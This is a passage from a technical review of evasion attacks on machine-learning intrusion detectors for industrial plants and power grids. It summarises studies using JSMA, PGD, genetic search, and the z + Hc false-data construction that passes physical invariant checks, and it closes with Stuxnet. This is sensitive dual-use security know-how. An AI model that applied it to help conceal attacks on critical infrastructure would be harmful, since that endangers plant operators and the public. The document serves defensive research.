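But JSMA picks the sensors to which the model is most sensitive, and the intruder may hold different ones. The easy remedy is to set the score of every unreachable feature to zero and search among the rest. The four-feature detector worked by hand earlier shows the cost. Its attack probability starts at 0.85, and this is how far an intruder can lower it by moving the reachable readings to the most helpful end of their range:

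| Reachable features | Lowest attack probability | Does the alarm stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 0.19 | yes |
| Commands | 0.49 | yes, barely |
| Level and motor current | 0.73 | no |

Here, an attacker who controls the right sensor can achieve more than one who controls two others. Limiting only the number of features an attacker can change does not account for this difference.

Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci, in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, measured the cost on BATADAL. They ran PGD against an autoencoder and let it change between one and all 51 of the features, always choosing the most influential ones for each record:

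| Features the attack could change | Attempts that failed | Estimated evasion among attacks caught before |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 22.7% | 63% |
| 37 | 24.7% | 59% |
| 25 | 26.7% | 56% |
| 13 | 42.1% | 31% |
| 1 | 60.9% | about 0% |

The last column is inferred. With one feature, the attack appears to succeed 39% of the time, but the average change in those successes was smaller than a single step of PGD. The detector must have missed almost all of those records even without the attack. If so, it originally caught about 61% of the attack records, which is the baseline for the failures in the other rows.

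On this reading, halving the number of features lowered the evasion rate only slightly, and cutting the number to a quarter halved the rate. An intruder who controlled an arbitrary quarter of the features would probably do worse. Zizzo and colleagues hid some attacks by altering the readings of a single sensor, so the result for one feature is not a general limit. They adjusted whole sequences of readings against a different detector, while Flatscher and colleagues fixed the choice of features at the first step.

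Intruders also tend to gain access to sensors in groups, as with the voltage recorders in the grid-event study. An intruder who takes over a controller gets all of its sensors, so changing few features, as JSMA does, matters only when the intruder has to compromise each sensor separately.

### Checks based on the plant's own rules

An invariant is a relation that always holds in normal operation, such as "either the valve is open and water flows, or the valve is closed and it doesn't". Some invariants include a delay. One of 23 rules for the SWaT plant requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the tank level falls to 500 millimetres.

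Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested whether such rules stop an attacker who can fool a neural detector. They adapted FGSM by giving each kind of device its own step size (1% or 10% for sensors, half the range for valves and the full range for pumps). The rules easily caught this attack. They then added a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of pump and valve states and keeps those that pass the rules with the least change. On data from SWaT and WADI, the combined attack got past the rules and reduced the detector's accuracy by more than 50% on average.

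That fall in accuracy reflects false alarms as well as hidden attacks, because Jia and colleagues also altered normal records to trigger alarms. In a SWaT test that changed both sensors and actuators, the detector still caught 84% of the attacks, and the researchers attribute much of the lost accuracy to false alarms. Their attacker also learns whether each candidate passes the rules. In a working plant, every failed attempt could raise an alarm, which is why Erba and colleagues ruled out such queries for their black-box attacker.

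The source of the rules also matters. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Data-Driven Invariant Checkers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Maiti, Yoong and colleagues) compared rules that a program mined from SWaT's logs with rules that engineers derived from the plant's requirements. The logs rarely showed the backup pump in use. When the researchers inserted records in which the two pumps legitimately swapped roles, the mined rules raised false alarms on 99.4% of the normal records, up from 0.1%. Four other manipulations raised the miss rate from 5.6% to at most 12.2%.

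The engineers' rules correctly raised no alarm over the swapped pumps, but how well they detect real attacks is less clear. Maiti and colleagues write that the rules detect four of the five manipulations, then that they missed none, and in the conclusion that they cannot detect that an attack is under way. The first two statements are consistent if the harmless pump swap does not count as an attack, but the third contradicts both. The study also tested the checkers on random records that the rules themselves had labelled, which shows whether a program has learned a rule but not whether the rule detects an attack.

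Even perfect rules check only whether readings agree, so an intruder who controls every reading in a rule can satisfy it with false values, as in the earlier example with three meters. The general form for a power grid uses the standard linear model, z = Hx + e. Here x is the state of the grid, H describes how each measurement depends on it, and e is noise. If the intruder adds Hc to the measurements, they become

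z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

which is exactly what the meters would show if the grid were in the state x + c.

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) used this construction to attack a random forest on a simulated grid with 14 nodes. The search varies c at random and keeps the versions to which the forest assigns the lowest attack probability. It uses only the forest's output, not gradients, so it needs no surrogate. The macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33, although every altered record obeyed the grid equations. In a variant where some lines had no meters, the miss rate reached 74%, and retraining on physically valid attacks reduced it to 47%.

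An attack that obeys the equations needs access to more measurements than JSMA does, because an intruder who fakes a change in one part of the grid's state has to falsify every measurement that depends on it. Physical checks therefore make sparse attacks harder, but they don't stop an intruder with broad access.

Hoque and colleagues also tested a check that learns the usual pattern of grid states and raises an alarm when a state departs from it. On a simulated grid with 118 nodes, it detected every false shift that grew by at least 0.05 degrees per time step. It detected 48% of shifts that grew by 0.02 degrees per step, while a check that looks for sudden changes detected 14% and raised more false alarms. An intruder who coordinates false data at many nodes could still stay close to the usual pattern.

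### Newer attacks and a real plant

Recent attacks depart further from JSMA's approach of altering a single row of data. The attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* changes only the arrival times of network observations and leaves every value intact, so checking an invariant that compares values may reveal nothing false. *Baiting AI* (2026) describes an adversary that learns by trial and error and needs little knowledge of the detector. It also criticises ConAML, an earlier framework for attacks under linear physical constraints, for not going beyond simulation.

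According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), several new attacks use physical rules to find convincing false data, but nobody has measured how much a strict conservation law reduces the attacker's options. For JSMA, this would be easy to test on stored data by counting how many of the records that fool the classifier still satisfy an equation like the one for the tank.

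Tests on simulated plants may also overstate how well detectors work. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium facility, allowing false alarms on only 0.1% of normal data. In the simulation, the classical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances at the second of four severity levels. Detection rates fell unevenly on the real facility's data, and neural networks did worst. The two processes were different, so the simulation may not be the only reason for the gap.

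### What real intruders have done

Stuxnet is the clearest real case of concealment. The malware changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges and sent false sensor readings to hide the change. The attacks of Erba and colleagues have a similar aim, and they also make the data the monitoring system receives differ from what the machines are doing. Hoque and colleagues cite the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid, in which digital intrusions caused large outages.

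None of these studies documents an intruder using JSMA, or any other gradient-based attack, against a detector in a working plant. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful evasion raises no alarm and operators may not publish the ones they discover. But the known cases show that intruders can cause serious damage without such attacks.
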